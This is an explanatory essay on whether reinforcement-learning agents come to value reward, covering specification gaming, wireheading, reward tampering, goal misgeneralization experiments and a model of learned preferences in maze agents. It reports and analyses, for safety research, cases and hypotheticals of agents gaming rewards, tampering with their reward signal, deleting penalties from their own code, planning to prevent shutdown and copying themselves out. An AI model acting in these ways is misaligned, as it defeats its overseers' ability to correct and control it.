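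Even careful designers tend to write rewards with this weakness. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy point out that reward functions often mix what people want for its own sake with what they want as a means to something else. For example, steps are a means to fitness, and rewarding them does no harm until the agent finds a way to increase the step count without improving fitness.

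In Byrnes's account, human brains also run on reinforcement learning, but innate social instincts keep most people from being callous. Humans therefore needn't be a counterexample to his argument. He thinks people can't learn decency just by observing others. Someone who watches a man queue for ice cream learns that queueing leads to ice cream and that nobody minds. An observer who likes ice cream may then join the queue, but watching the man doesn't create a new desire to behave as he does. Most people also want to fit in to some degree, which Byrnes attributes to an innate drive. His argument would fail if an agent with no social reward came to care about others just by growing up among them.

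Another objection is that trained agents don't maximise their reward functions perfectly. Byrnes accepts this but says it gives no reason to expect kindness. An agent can make mistakes, have inconsistent preferences or want a mixture of many things, and still not care whether people live or die. This reply makes his conclusion easier to defend, but it also means that existing agents provide little evidence for it. MuZero has no concern for people, but that lack is dangerous only in an agent that represents people and can make plans that affect them.

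### The evidence from specification gaming

For evidence, Byrnes cites the experience of people who built reinforcement learning and planning systems before language models became dominant, and a 2020 DeepMind blog post on specification gaming. The researcher Victoria Krakovna keeps a long list of such cases, including a student's program for five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an infinite board. The program learned to crash its opponent by requesting moves extremely far away, and won by default. In another well-known case, an agent in the boat-racing game *Coast Runners* collected points by driving in circles while on fire. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) cites a robotic gripper that only appeared to grasp an object because it had placed itself between the object and the camera.

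These cases show that very different algorithms exploit loopholes in very different tasks, but not how often. People list cases that are striking and leave out agents that learned the intended behavior, such as a robot that learned to stack blocks. A list of 100 cases would mean a failure rate of 10% if researchers had trained 1,000 agents, and 0.1% if they had trained 100,000.

The lists also miss failures. When a boat drives in circles, the programmers usually change the reward function or the environment and train it again, which Byrnes calls "the usual agent debugging loop". They may publish only the version that worked, so first drafts of reward functions could fail much more often than published agents do. Estimating how often they fail would require counting every first draft, including the unremarkable ones. Byrnes also expects the debugging loop to stop working once an agent can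 foresee that its programmers might switch it off, because the agent will then plan to prevent that.

Some entries are only loosely related to brain-like AGI. The tic-tac-toe program, for example, came from an evolutionary algorithm, which keeps the programs that score best and makes varied copies of them. The case supports Byrnes's broad claim about search, but it is little evidence of what a critic would learn to value, because the algorithm doesn't train one.

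Specification gaming also does not reveal the agent's motives. The boat may have been trying to get points, or it may only have developed a habit of turning left near certain objects. Both would produce the same circles in that game but could lead to very different behaviour elsewhere.

### Turner's argument that the agent would not want reward

Turner's definition of a "reward optimizer" separates getting reward from wanting it. Such an agent reliably prefers reward without the task to the task without reward. If a person were a reward optimizer in this sense, they would rather have the brain's reward signal without the pizza than the pizza without the signal. Turner thinks reinforcement learning is unlikely to produce agents like this, for three reasons:

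1. Reward changes the network so that rewarded actions become more likely in similar situations. PPO satisfies this by construction. MuZero does so less directly, through its critic, its predictions of reward and the results of its searches.
2. The change builds on what the network was already responding to. Suppose that a person presses a button to reward a robot for putting trash in a can. The robot has been responding to the trash, so the reward strengthens trash-related habits, not a desire for button presses. This is plausible for today's game-playing agents, which start with no concept of reward, though only studies of their internals could confirm it.
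3. By the time an agent understands the button, it already has other values. It can foresee that pressing the button would replace them, so it decides not to. No current game-playing agent has this kind of foresight about itself.

Turner concludes that an advanced agent won't mainly want reward, although he expects it to have some weaker desires for reward. He originally wrote that reward reinforces whatever computations came before it. In November 2022 he withdrew this as a general claim about policy-gradient methods, which include PPO. He now says that reward makes certain actions more likely in certain situations.

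One objection is that training selects for agents that get a lot of reward. Turner replies that training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If the cheese is the only yellow object in every training maze, an agent that wants reward, one that wants cheese and one that wants yellow objects will do equally well. He adds that evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, but didn't produce people who care mainly about that.

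Some theorems in reinforcement learning guarantee that an agent will find the policy with the most reward, which seems to contradict Turner. Value iteration, one of the algorithms they cover, keeps a table with a value for every state. It repeatedly replaces each value with the highest sum the agent can get from one action, adding the immediate reward to the discounted value of the next state. If a drug worth 1,000 is fifty steps away and the discount is 0.9, then after enough rounds the drug makes the agent's present state worth about 1,000 × 0.9⁵⁰, or roughly 5. Nearby cheese is worth only 1, so the agent heads for the drug.

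The guarantee requires the algorithm to take every state and action into account. Turner points out that a real agent that tried everything would soon destroy itself. An agent that never tries the drug gets no reward from it to propagate back through its values, so it may never acquire the desire that the theorem predicts, just as many people never do.

Turner and Quintin Pope developed these ideas into shard theory. In this theory, an agent's values consist of many learned influences on its decisions, called shards, which become active in different situations. A robot might have one shard that steers it towards trash when trash is in view and another that steers it away from stairs, and neither shard needs to refer to reward.

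Byrnes replies that shard theorists are mostly thinking of model-free policy-gradient methods, which don't search or plan, whereas he expects AGI to plan. In 2023 Turner added a note to his essay that limits it to the model-free setting and names PPO as an example. MuZero, by contrast, searches for plans with high predicted reward, so reward is an optimization target for it in a fairly literal sense, although the predictions can be wrong.

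Shard theorists could answer that a planning agent also has to learn what to value. Its critic learns from whatever accompanied reward in training, so the agent will plan towards cheese or corners, not necessarily towards the reward signal. Turner wrote in 2022 that he had considered a few model-based designs and thought the main lessons applied to them, though the design would substantially affect which values developed.

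Byrnes accepts much of this, since he also says that the critic, not the reward function, judges complex plans. He and Turner differ mainly on what the critic is likely to value. If an agent receives reward when its supervisor smiles, Byrnes expects it to value the smile rather than being kind, because a smile is easier to learn to recognise, comes closer in time to the reward, and correlates better with it. Turner thinks researchers should stop looking for a reward function that is safe to maximise and instead use reward to build good motives step by step. Small agents can help here, because experimenters can pair several features with the reward and then separate them to see which one the agent pursues.

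Turner now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022, partly because language models are trained on text about reward before their reinforcement learning begins. A brain-like AGI that learned from scratch would not have had this earlier training. His original argument may therefore apply better to brain-like AGI than to the most capable systems of 2026.

### Cohen, Hutter and Osborne's argument about control of the reward

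Cohen and his co-authors start from an agent that does plan to maximise reward, and ask how it would interpret its reward. In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen describes a magic box that displays how good the world is as a number from 0 to 1. A camera films the box, software reads the number, and the agent receives it as reward. Because the box is always right, it removes the usual difficulty of measuring what people care about.

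The agent still has two explanations for its rewards. They might follow the number on the box or the number the camera records. Normally the two numbers are the same, but if the agent holds a card with a 1 on it in front of the camera, it receives a reward of 1 whatever the box displays. Cohen and colleagues argue that no observation can refute the second explanation, because the agent receives only what comes through the camera.

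An agent that plans far enough ahead has a reason to try the card even if it thinks the second explanation is unlikely. Suppose that honest work earns 0.7 per step, and the agent gives the second explanation a probability of 1%. The agent gives up at most 0.7 by trying the card for one step. If the card works, the agent can earn 0.3 more on each of the next 1,000 steps, or 300 in total. The expected gain is 1% of 300, or 3, which is more than the 0.7 it could lose, so the agent should try the card.

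The discount can change this result. If there is no time limit and the discount is 0.9, the extra rewards are worth 0.3 × (0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 2.7 now. One per cent of that is 0.027, so the test isn't worth making. With DreamerV3's discount of 0.997, the extra rewards are worth about 100 and the expected gain is about 1, so the agent should try the card.

Interfering with one's own reward in this way is called wireheading. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* treats it as a special case of reward hacking in which the agent manipulates the measurement itself. Wireheading could endanger people because an agent that gets its reward by holding up a card would also want to stop anyone from taking the card away. The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* reports the conclusion that a sufficiently advanced agent would outcompete people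 for resources such as energy, leaving none for growing food. Cohen and Hutter write in The Decoder that deploying such an agent would probably be incompatible with humanity's survival.

The argument depends on several conditions, most of which today's agents don't meet.

| What the argument needs | Do today's agents satisfy it? |
|---|---|
| The agent plans to maximise reward over a long period | Partly: MuZero does, but only within a game |
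| It considers that reward might follow the signal instead of what the signal reports | No: their models cover only the game |
| It has no strong built-in bias against this explanation | Unknown |
| It experiments deliberately when the information is worth the cost | Mostly no: they explore largely through random choices |
| Some action can reach the signal | No, apart from rare software bugs |
| It can defeat people who try to stop it | No: they can win only inside their games |

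Towards AI's *Can Reinforcement Learning Agents Learn to Game The System?*, a summary of the paper, lists the last two conditions among its assumptions. According to the summary, an AI with a restricted set of actions may have no way to reach its reward, but internet access could open up many complex actions.

*AIXIjs* (2017) simulates simplified versions of AIXI, a theoretical agent that weighs every computable explanation of its observations and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. In one small grid world, the experimenters included a tile that lets the agent alter its own sensors so that every later reward is about 10¹⁶. No other reward in that world is nearly as large, so using the tile is the best policy for an agent that maximises the reward it receives. The demonstration illustrates why such an agent would tamper with its sensors, but it doesn't show that training would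 produce one, because AIXI maximises reward by definition.

Turner agrees that AIXI would take over its reward signal, but he doesn't think AIXI describes what any real training process would produce as it improved. If trained agents care about trash or cheese, they have no reason to want the card in front of the camera.

In *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, Everitt, Kumar and Hutter propose a design called current-RF optimization (RF stands for reward function), which would remove part of the problem even in an agent that does maximise reward. (Hutter also co-wrote the paper with Cohen.) The agent scores every imagined future with the reward function it has now, including futures in which it has changed that function. Rewriting the function to return 10¹⁶ therefore gains the agent nothing, because it still scores that future with the present function. The design doesn't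 by itself solve the problem of the card, where the reward function is unchanged but gets false input from the camera.

Cohen and his co-authors also discuss possible remedies, although they have concerns about each. One is myopia, or making the agent care only about the near future, as the discount of 0.9 did. Others are risk aversion, imitating people, and inferring the goal from people's behavior. Another is quantilization, in which the agent picks at random from fairly good actions that a safe policy might have taken, instead of always taking the best one.

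### The penalty that has never fired

Turner expects an agent to leave the reward button alone to protect its values. Pope points out in a footnote to Turner's essay that the same motive could lead the agent to take control of the button so that no one could use it to change those values. Byrnes gives a related example, in which part of the reward function has never been triggered and so has had no effect on what the agent wants. A sufficiently capable agent that understood this might delete that part before it could have any effect.

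Suppose a warehouse robot gets reward for moving boxes and a penalty of 30 for blocking a fire exit. It has never blocked one, so its critic has learned nothing about fire exits. The robot now considers stacking boxes against the exit for the next month. This would save time, and its critic values the plan at 10. The robot knows how its training works and foresees that the penalty would soon train it to stop. Deleting the penalty from its code would take effort worth 1.

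The best plan depends on how the robot scores its options.

| How the robot scores plans | Keep the exit clear | Block it and leave the penalty | Delete the penalty, then block it |
|---|---|---|---|
| With its present critic | 0 | About 0, because it would soon stop | 10 − 1 = 9 |
| By the reward it expects to receive | 0 | 10 − 30 = −20 | 10 − 1 = 9 |
| With its present reward function | 0 | 10 − 30 = −20 | 10 − 30 − 1 = −21 |

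As Turner would expect, the robot in the first row doesn't want reward, but it still deletes the penalty so it can keep stacking boxes. The robot in the second row, the kind Cohen and his colleagues describe, also deletes the penalty, and it would gain even more by rewriting its reward function to output the maximum. Only the third robot, which uses Everitt and colleagues' design, keeps the exit clear.

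A few penalties in training would also protect the first robot. If the learning rate is 0.1 and each attempt to block the exit brings a total of 10 − 30 = −20, the critic's estimate falls from 10 to 7, then to 4.3, 1.9 and −0.3. Deleting the penalty lowers the total by 1, so by the critic's estimate it is still worthwhile after three attempts but not after four. By then the critic gives blocking the exit a negative value, so the robot has no reason to remove the penalty.

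Designers could therefore trigger each penalty on purpose during training, perhaps in simulation. This is practical for fire exits but much harder for the acts that worry Byrnes most, such as an AGI copying itself onto outside computers. Nobody wants such an act to happen even once in the real world, and a capable agent might treat a simulated version differently. The critic might generalise from similar penalties, but designers can't rely on this without testing it.

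Most mistaken values are easier to correct. Byrnes notes that when an agent carries out a plan because its critic overrated it, the reward function then lowers the critic's estimate. If the agent keeps learning, as a brain-like AGI would, the mistake tends to disappear. He sees two exceptions. One is an irreversible act, such as editing the reward function or making a copy that escapes. The other is an experience the agent deliberately avoids, because the reward function can't correct an estimate the agent never tests.

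In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes gives a human example of such avoidance. Many people refuse to try a highly addictive drug because they don't want to become addicted. Their reward function would produce a high reward if they took the drug, but their value function assigns a low value to the plan of taking it, so they never experience that reward. Some people also change how their bodies respond. An alcoholic may take disulfiram, which makes drinking unpleasant, and someone addicted to opioids may take naltrexone, which blocks the effects of opioids. Byrnes regards this as people editing their own reward function to match their values.

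These choices seem admirable because we look at them from the person's side. But a programmer who writes an agent's reward function loses a means of correcting the agent if it disables part of that function to protect values the programmer never intended.

The human example shows that a learner can protect its values from its own reward function, but not how often this happens. Some people try the drug and become addicted. Those who refuse have learned, mostly from other people, what addiction does and that it could happen to them, and they can get the pills. An agent that learned only from its own experience would have no such warning. *Emergence of Addictive Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2018) studies an agent playing the video game *Snake* with a "drug" fruit alongside the ordinary food. An agent like this can learn what the fruit does only by eating it, so it can't refuse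 the first one for the reason a person would.

The warehouse robot must understand that it has a reward function, predict how a penalty would change its future behaviour, and have some way to edit the code. MuZero and DreamerV3 meet none of these conditions. Their world models predict what happens in the game, not what the next training update will do to their own networks, and their actions are moves or button presses.

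Access is sometimes easier to get than it seems. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) mentions a bug in some versions of *Super Mario* that lets a player run arbitrary code by making a particular sequence of moves. An agent could in principle use such a bug to reach its score, or even its reward function. Experimenters can also provide access deliberately, as *AIXIjs* did with its tile. Self-knowledge is harder to add. An agent that learns from scratch could discover how penalties change its behaviour only if its reward function changed repeatedly during training and something led its world model to predict the results.

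## Behavioural experiments on the goals that agents learn

Byrnes expects a critic to value whatever is easiest to recognise among the things that come with reward, such as a supervisor's smile. Turner expects reward to build on whatever the network was already responding to. Both claims concern which feature an agent will pick when several fit the reward, and experiments on small agents can test them. Experimenters write a correct reward function, pair another feature with the reward throughout training, and then build test levels where the two no longer occur together.

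Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021) showed in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that a deep reinforcement learning agent can keep its skills in such a test but use them for the wrong goal. They believed their demonstrations of this were the first. Their 2022 version, published at the machine learning conference ICML, called the failure goal misgeneralization. They trained all their agents with PPO.

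### CoinRun

In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin at the far right. A program generates the levels, so the agent can't succeed by memorising a route. Koch and colleagues trained their agent on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps, which took about 30 hours on one graphics processor. They then tested it on new levels where the coin lay at a random but reachable spot. The agent still dodged the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin. It sometimes ran into the coin by accident, but often missed it and carried on to the end of the level.

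In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment with a different model-free algorithm and ten training runs, each starting from different random weights. This makes it unlikely that the failure was specific to PPO or to one unlucky run. They also made the coin invisible, and the agents earned nearly the same reward as when they could see it, so the coins they collected were ones that happened to lie in their way.

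During training, "get the coin" and "go right" always led to the same reward, so the learner's inductive bias, its tendency to settle on some solutions rather than others that fit the data equally well, determined which goal it learned. Koch and colleagues expect learners to favour a proxy goal when it is simpler than the real one, gives frequent feedback where the real reward is rare, or is easier to predict. "Go right" is about as simple as a goal can be, since the agent can pursue it by pressing one button most of the time.

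They then trained more agents with the coin placed randomly in up to 10% of the training levels. The larger this share, the less often the agent passed the coin by, and even 2% helped. Shah and colleagues instead varied the coin's position within the last fifth of the level, and their agents went for the coin wherever it lay in the test.

It is a little surprising that moving the coin in only 2% of levels helps, because an agent that always runs right loses at most 2% of the available reward, so training puts little pressure on it to change. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that training for the highest average reward can leave a proxy goal in place when the situations that expose it are rare enough. It proposes training on regret, the gap between the agent's score and the best possible one. The theorem shows only that the proxy can survive, so it doesn't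 contradict the finding that 2% is enough to help in CoinRun. In both experiments, though, the researchers already knew to vary the coin's position.

### Where the actor and the critic disagree

PPO's critic does not influence behaviour after training, so it could assign high value to one thing while the actor pursues another. Koch and colleagues found this in CoinRun.

They first compared the critic's estimates on 950 images from different stages of the levels, with and without a coin in view. The estimates were much higher near the end of a level, and the coin made no discernible difference. Maps of which pixels affected the estimate highlighted the end wall at least as much as the coin. The critic had apparently learned to value being at the wall.

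In the next experiment, the agent could pass through the end wall. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, so if the actor shared the critic's preference, it should have stopped there or come back. The agent reached the wall 114 times and ran straight through it every time. This behaviour fits the goal "move right" better than "reach the end of the level", which had seemed a fair description until then. An ordinary wall had hidden the difference because it stops the agent from moving any further right.

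So the same rewards in the same game produced different proxy goals in the actor and the critic, and which one controls behaviour depends on the agent's design. An agent that planned with this critic, as MuZero plans with its own, might well stop at the wall. Byrnes's argument is about what the critic values, but the choices PPO agents make are evidence about the actor. Koch and colleagues compared the actor and critic only in CoinRun, so it is hard to say how often their goals diverge.

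### Mazes, keys and shields

Koch and colleagues' first maze task resembles CoinRun. During training, the cheese was always in the top right corner, and the agent learned to reach it. When the researchers put the cheese elsewhere, the agent still went to the corner.

The researchers suspected that the agents in both games had learned goals based on position because moving in one direction is such a simple rule, so in their second maze task they trained the agent to reach a yellow gem placed at random. In the test, it had to choose between a yellow star and a red gem, and it went for the star except when it occasionally got stuck in a corner. The 2022 version used different objects, and there the agent chose the yellow one 89% of the time. This is harder to call a mistake, because nothing in the training indicated whether the designers wanted gems or yellow things, and a person who had only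 the reward function couldn't tell either.

In the keys and chests task, the proxy was collecting keys, which the agent needed to open chests. Only opening a chest brought reward. Training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. Test mazes had twice as many keys as chests, so half the keys were useless. The agent still tended to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although the delay lowered its discounted reward. It occasionally tried to reach the keys in the inventory display at the top of the screen. Marklund and colleagues warned that designers put means into the reward function as if they were ends. In this task the designers rewarded only opening chests, and the agent still learned to treat keys as an end.

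Temporal-difference learning explains this. A key that reliably leads to a chest gains value from the chest, just as the maze corridor gained value from the junction, and the key keeps that value when the chests run out. A critic that also tracked how many chests were left would do better in the test, but the tracking would not have helped in the training mazes.

Shah and colleagues found a milder case in a grid world with apples, monsters and shields. Agents gained 1 point for collecting an apple and lost 1 for colliding with a monster. A shield brought no points but destroyed the next monster to hit the agent. In episodes of 25 steps, monsters were nearly always around, so shields were nearly always useful. When agents trained on these short episodes played for 200 steps, they often destroyed every monster early on but kept collecting shields, and so collected fewer apples. They still collected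 some apples, so their behaviour lay between the intended goal and the extreme proxy. Agents trained on episodes of 100 steps had met situations without monsters, and behaved almost identically to agents trained on 200 steps.

All these agents had stopped learning before the test. A brain-like AGI would keep learning, as the agent did in another of Shah and colleagues' experiments. That agent earned a point for each tree it chopped in a grid with at most ten trees, and it acted and learned in one continuous run with no resets. New trees appeared more often when more were standing. By the paper's formula, the chance of a new tree was about 22% with five trees left, 9% with one, and one in a million with none. At first the agent was so clumsy that chopping faster always earned it more points. When it became good at chopping, it cut down every tree in most copies of its world and earned almost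 nothing for a long period. It then learned to hold back when trees were scarce.

One could call this ignorance instead of a wrong goal, since the agent had never seen what clearing the grid would do. Either way, the experiment supports Byrnes's view that continued learning tends to correct a mistaken value. It also supports his exception for irreversible acts, because when the experimenters set the chance of regrowth from an empty grid to zero, the agent still cut down every tree and never recovered.

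### Following a bad guide

Researchers built most of these tasks to produce the failure, but Shah and colleagues found their best-known example in an agent that another team had developed to learn from others. The agent moves through a simulated 3D world with obstacles and five coloured spheres. It has to discover the correct order in which to visit the spheres, which changes every episode. It receives a reward for visiting the next correct sphere and a penalty for visiting a wrong one. In training, a partner bot that knew the order was sometimes present, and could disappear partway through an episode. The agent learned to follow the bot and to remember the order after it had gone. Following the bot earned no reward in itself, although training included an extra task of predicting where the bot was.

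In the test, the experimenters replaced the expert bot with one that always went to a wrong sphere. The agent followed it and collected repeated penalties, scoring far worse than a random policy, which would usually score 0 or 1. In a different test, they turned the agent's view upside down, and it got stuck in one place. That was a failure of skill, and it hurt the agent's score less than skilfully following the wrong bot did.

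The agent's input included its past rewards, so it had the information it needed to notice from its falling rewards that the bot was wrong. But a reward in the input is only another observation, which changes behaviour only if training has taught the network to use it, and in training the bot had never been wrong.

By Turner's definition, a reward optimizer reliably prefers reward to everything that has accompanied it. Such an agent would have abandoned the bot after a few penalties, and this one didn't. The result therefore supports Turner for model-free agents, but it doesn't settle the matter, because the agent might have had some tendency to seek reward without knowing that exploring would bring more of it. Byrnes could also point out that the agent learned a strong habit of following the bot, which is very different from caring what happens to it.

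The agent's developers suggested training with a wider range of partners, a remedy much like the one in CoinRun. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that their examples are little evidence of how often agents learn wrong goals, since they deliberately designed many of them to show the failure. To learn how common wrong goals are, or which ones to expect, researchers would have to train many agents systematically and record what they all do.

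### Brown and Young's maze agents

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, used PPO to train 298 agents to reach a goal object in 8-by-8 mazes. The agents saw the mazes as images of 128 by 128 pixels. Reaching the goal gave a reward of 1 and ended the episode, and every other step gave a reward of −0.1. The goal had one of three colours (black, red or blue) and one of four shapes (cross, plus, diamond or ring), making 12 possible goals.

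Twelve agents trained on a single goal for 3 million steps. Copies of them then trained for another 3 million steps on a second goal, any of the eight red or black objects. This gave 96 agents trained in two stages. The other 190 agents had a worthless second object, a distractor, in their mazes at some stage of training.

Brown and Young tested the agents in mazes with two objects and recorded which one each agent reached first, or whether it reached neither within 200 steps. They added a new colour, green, and two new shapes, a circle and a hollow diamond. The resulting 24 objects form 276 pairs, and each agent played 100 episodes with every pair, for a total of more than 8 million episodes. Most of these mazes have no correct answer, so the study covers how goals generalise as well as whether they go wrong.

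Brown and Young first asked whether an agent's choices were consistent with one another. Training had never rewarded a choice between two unfamiliar objects, so the agents could have behaved erratically. The test gives every object a score and assumes that

probability of choosing A over B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B)).

If A scores 1 point more than B, the agent should choose A 73% of the time. If B also scores 1 point more than C, the agent should choose A over C 88% of the time. No set of scores would fit an agent that preferred A to B, B to C and C to A. For each agent, Brown and Young worked out the scores from three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict the rest. They predicted the preferred object correctly in 89.73% of the held-out pairs, excluding near-ties where the two rates differed by less than 10 percentage points.

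So a single scale of preference describes these agents well, but that doesn't mean they deliberate. A network that responded slightly more strongly to crosses than to red things would choose consistently without representing either as a goal.

After agents were trained on one goal, shape usually influenced their later choices more than colour did. Of all the shapes and colours, the cross had the strongest influence. Black had the weakest, probably because the maze walls were also black. Brown and Young relate the stronger influence of shape to earlier findings about convolutional networks, the type of image-processing network their agents used.

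However, Koch and colleagues' maze agent also used a convolutional network, and it preferred colour. The two results may conflict less than they seem to, because some shapes attract agents much more strongly than others. Brown and Young compare an agent whose goal was a red cross with one whose goal was a red diamond. The first strongly preferred crosses to red things, while the second strongly preferred red things and liked diamonds only a little. A gem may be another shape that attracts agents weakly. The studies also used different networks and images, so it would be unwise to expect every agent with a convolutional network to prefer shape.

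### What earlier training leaves behind

Brown and Young found that an agent's early goals persisted after it trained on a later one. An agent that trained on a blue diamond and then on a cross still preferred blue things and diamonds more strongly than an agent trained only on the cross. The pattern generally held across the two-stage agents.

Early training also affected what the agents learned later. When the two goals shared a feature, the second stage strengthened the agent's preference for it, while the agent's preference for the second goal's new feature grew much less than it would have otherwise. For instance, an agent that had learned to pursue a red diamond came to value red even more when its goal changed to a red cross, but it never valued crosses nearly as much as an agent that started with them. When the goals had no feature in common, reversing the order of the stages made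 no strong difference.

The training curves suggest a reason. An agent's reward often dropped when its goal changed, then recovered quickly. For some pairs of goals the reward did not drop, because the agent was already pursuing a feature that the new goal had. An agent that is already succeeding has little error left to learn from. Psychologists call a similar effect in animals "blocking". An animal that has learned that a light predicts food learns little about a sound that later accompanies the light.

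Byrnes's point that continued learning corrects mistakes has a limit, because old values can persist. The agent that kept valuing blue diamonds had carried on learning for 3 million steps, but its second set of mazes had no blue diamonds, so nothing contradicted the old value. Unlike the warehouse robot that deletes a penalty from its code, the agent did nothing to protect that value.

### Latent policy gradients

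Brown and Young went on to ask whether someone who knew only an agent's training history could predict its choices. Their method, latent policy gradients, replaces the network's 4.8 million parameters with ten hidden numbers, *w*, and simulates how training would change them. A table of fitted numbers, *S*, converts *w* into a value for each of the ten features, that is, four colours and six shapes. An object's value, *v*, is the value of its colour plus the value of its shape. In a maze with one object, the predicted probability that the agent reaches it is

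P = e^v / (1 + e^v),

so an agent should reach an object with a value of 0 half the time. With two objects, the probabilities of reaching the first, the second or neither are in proportion to e^v for the first, e^v for the second, and 1.

The simulation takes repeated steps that increase an objective,

J = P + τ × h(P), where h(P) = −P ln P − (1 − P) ln(1 − P).

The first term rewards reaching the goal. The second is largest when P is one half, so it stops the simulated agent from becoming perfectly reliable, and τ sets how strong this effect is. Let φ be a list with a 1 for each feature the goal has and a 0 for the others. Each step then changes *w* by

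(1 − τv) × P(1 − P) × Sᵀφ.

Sᵀφ is a fixed direction that depends only on the goal. The push along it disappears when v reaches 1/τ, and learning in that stage stops there. From this one can work out what happens to the value of anything else, X, that might appear in a test:

change in the value of X = (1/τ − goal's value before the stage) × K(X, goal) / K(goal, goal).

K measures how similarly the network represents two things. It is a sum of entries from a table, SSᵀ, with one entry for each pair of features. The first factor is the error, the difference between the goal's current value and the value it needs. The fraction determines how much of the correction carries over to X. Much the same happened in the corridor example, where updating one place's value also changed the values of places that the network represented similarly.

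### A worked case

Take an agent that trains only on a red cross. In Brown and Young's fitted table, red has an entry of 4.516 with itself and cross has 8.882, while the entry for red with cross is −0.414. Then

K(goal, goal) = 4.516 + 8.882 − 2 × 0.414 = 12.570.

Red receives (4.516 − 0.414) / 12.570, or about 33%, of any correction, and the cross shape receives the other 67%. The fitted τ is 0.698, so learning stops when the red cross has a value of 1.43, and the agent should then reach it 81% of the time. Before training, its value is −1.38, because an untrained agent isn't inclined to pursue anything. The error is therefore about 2.82, of which the cross shape gains 1.90 and red gains 0.92.

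In an agent that has already trained on a red diamond, the first stage raised the value of red to 0.67 and lowered the value of the cross shape to −0.71, since the entries for cross with diamond and for cross with red are both negative. The red cross therefore starts at −0.04, and the error is only 1.47. The cross shape still gets two thirds of the correction, but that is now 0.99, which brings its value to 0.28.

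| Training history | Value of red | Value of cross shape | Value of a red cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1.11 | −0.27 | −1.38 |
| Red cross | −0.19 | 1.63 | 1.43 |
| Red diamond | 0.67 | −0.71 | −0.04 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.15 | 0.28 | 1.43 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.13 | 1.30 | 2.43 |

(These values follow from the published parameters if each stage runs until the push disappears. Small differences in the sums come from rounding.)

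The agent trained only on the red cross and the one trained on the red diamond first should be equally good at reaching red crosses, so a developer who tested them only on that task would see no difference. They should behave differently in a maze with a blue cross and a red ring. For the agent trained only on the red cross, the predicted chances are 58% for the blue cross, 9% for the red ring and 33% for neither. For the agent trained on the red diamond first, they are 20%, 37% and 43%, so the earlier training is predicted to reverse the preference.

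The order of the two goals also matters. Reversing it makes the cross shape end at 1.30 instead of 0.28, which agrees with what Brown and Young saw in the real agents. The method does less well on the agent trained only on a red diamond. By these numbers, that agent should like red things and diamonds about equally, but the real agent strongly preferred red.

Distractors add a second part to the update to *w*. This part lowers the value of the distractor's features as long as the agent is still improving. The equations suggest that a developer could remove an old goal by keeping it visible in later training but not rewarding the agent for reaching it. If the later mazes leave the old goal out, its value can stay almost the same. In the example, the value of the diamond shape only falls from 0.76 after the first stage to 0.71 after the second.

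### How well the method predicts

The method has 57 adjustable numbers, shared by all 298 agents: the 55 entries of *S*, τ, and one starting value for *w*. Brown and Young measured the error in the method's predictions with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when the predicted probabilities match the observed ones exactly. They also tried simplified versions of the method to find out which parts mattered.

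| Method | Error when fitted to all agents | Error on two-stage agents when fitted only to single-stage ones |
|---|---|---|
| Latent policy gradients | 0.151 | 0.185 |
| Ignoring the order of the stages | 0.153 | 0.202 |
| Ignoring confusion between features | 0.177 | 0.207 |
| Using only the last stage | 0.204 | 0.264 |
| Guessing all outcomes equally likely | 0.368 | 0.378 |

When Brown and Young held back the agents from a quarter of the training histories and predicted them from the rest, the error rose only to 0.153, so the method had not just memorised its data. They also predicted two-stage agents from single-stage ones, which is harder because single-stage agents provide no example of one goal following another. The error was still about half that of guessing.

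Brown and Young's model performs worst when it ignores every stage but the last. Ignoring the order of the stages makes it surprisingly little worse, so order effects are real but account for a small part of the differences between agents. Brown and Young add that their model may not yet capture those effects fully.

A method that gives each agent a fixed score for each object cannot get the error below 0.092, and it needs 7,152 separate numbers to get that low. Latent policy gradients close almost four fifths of the gap between the error from guessing and this minimum. Excluding episodes that ended with neither object, they correctly predicted the preferred object in 79% of clear cases, compared with about 90% for scores based on an agent's own other choices. Observing the agent itself is therefore still the better way to predict its preferences, when that is feasible.

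### How predictable learned values are

All these studies infer an agent's goals from its choices. Koch and colleagues count an agent as having a goal if describing it that way helps to predict its behaviour. Their 2022 version calculates whether a path through a grid is better explained by an agent heading for some square or by a device with a fixed reaction to whatever is in front of it. The probability of an agent was 0.9999 for paths that led to the goal's former location, and 0.0674 for paths that wandered at random until they met a familiar route. The researchers constructed these paths themselves, so this tested the calculation and not a trained network. The calculation separates a wrong goal from no goal, but a set of habits that always led to the same square would also be classed as an agent. Telling such habits from a goal requires looking inside the network, as researchers have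 done with a maze-solving agent.

None of the agents had a world model or planned its moves, so the experiments show that goal misgeneralization can happen without either, but not how often it would happen in an agent that had both. In the keys and chests task, searching far enough ahead with correct reward predictions could reveal that the spare keys lead to nothing. In CoinRun, search might lead the agent to the coin, or it might take the agent more efficiently to the wall, to which the critic assigns a high value.

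CoinRun shows that the reward function alone isn't enough to predict what values an agent will learn. "Get the coin" and "go right" earned identical rewards in training, and the agents learned to go right, which nobody intended. But knowing more about the training can help. The training history of Brown and Young's agents predicted most of their clear preferences, including preferences between objects they had never encountered. Byrnes's guess about the smile is the same kind of prediction, based on which feature is easiest to learn.

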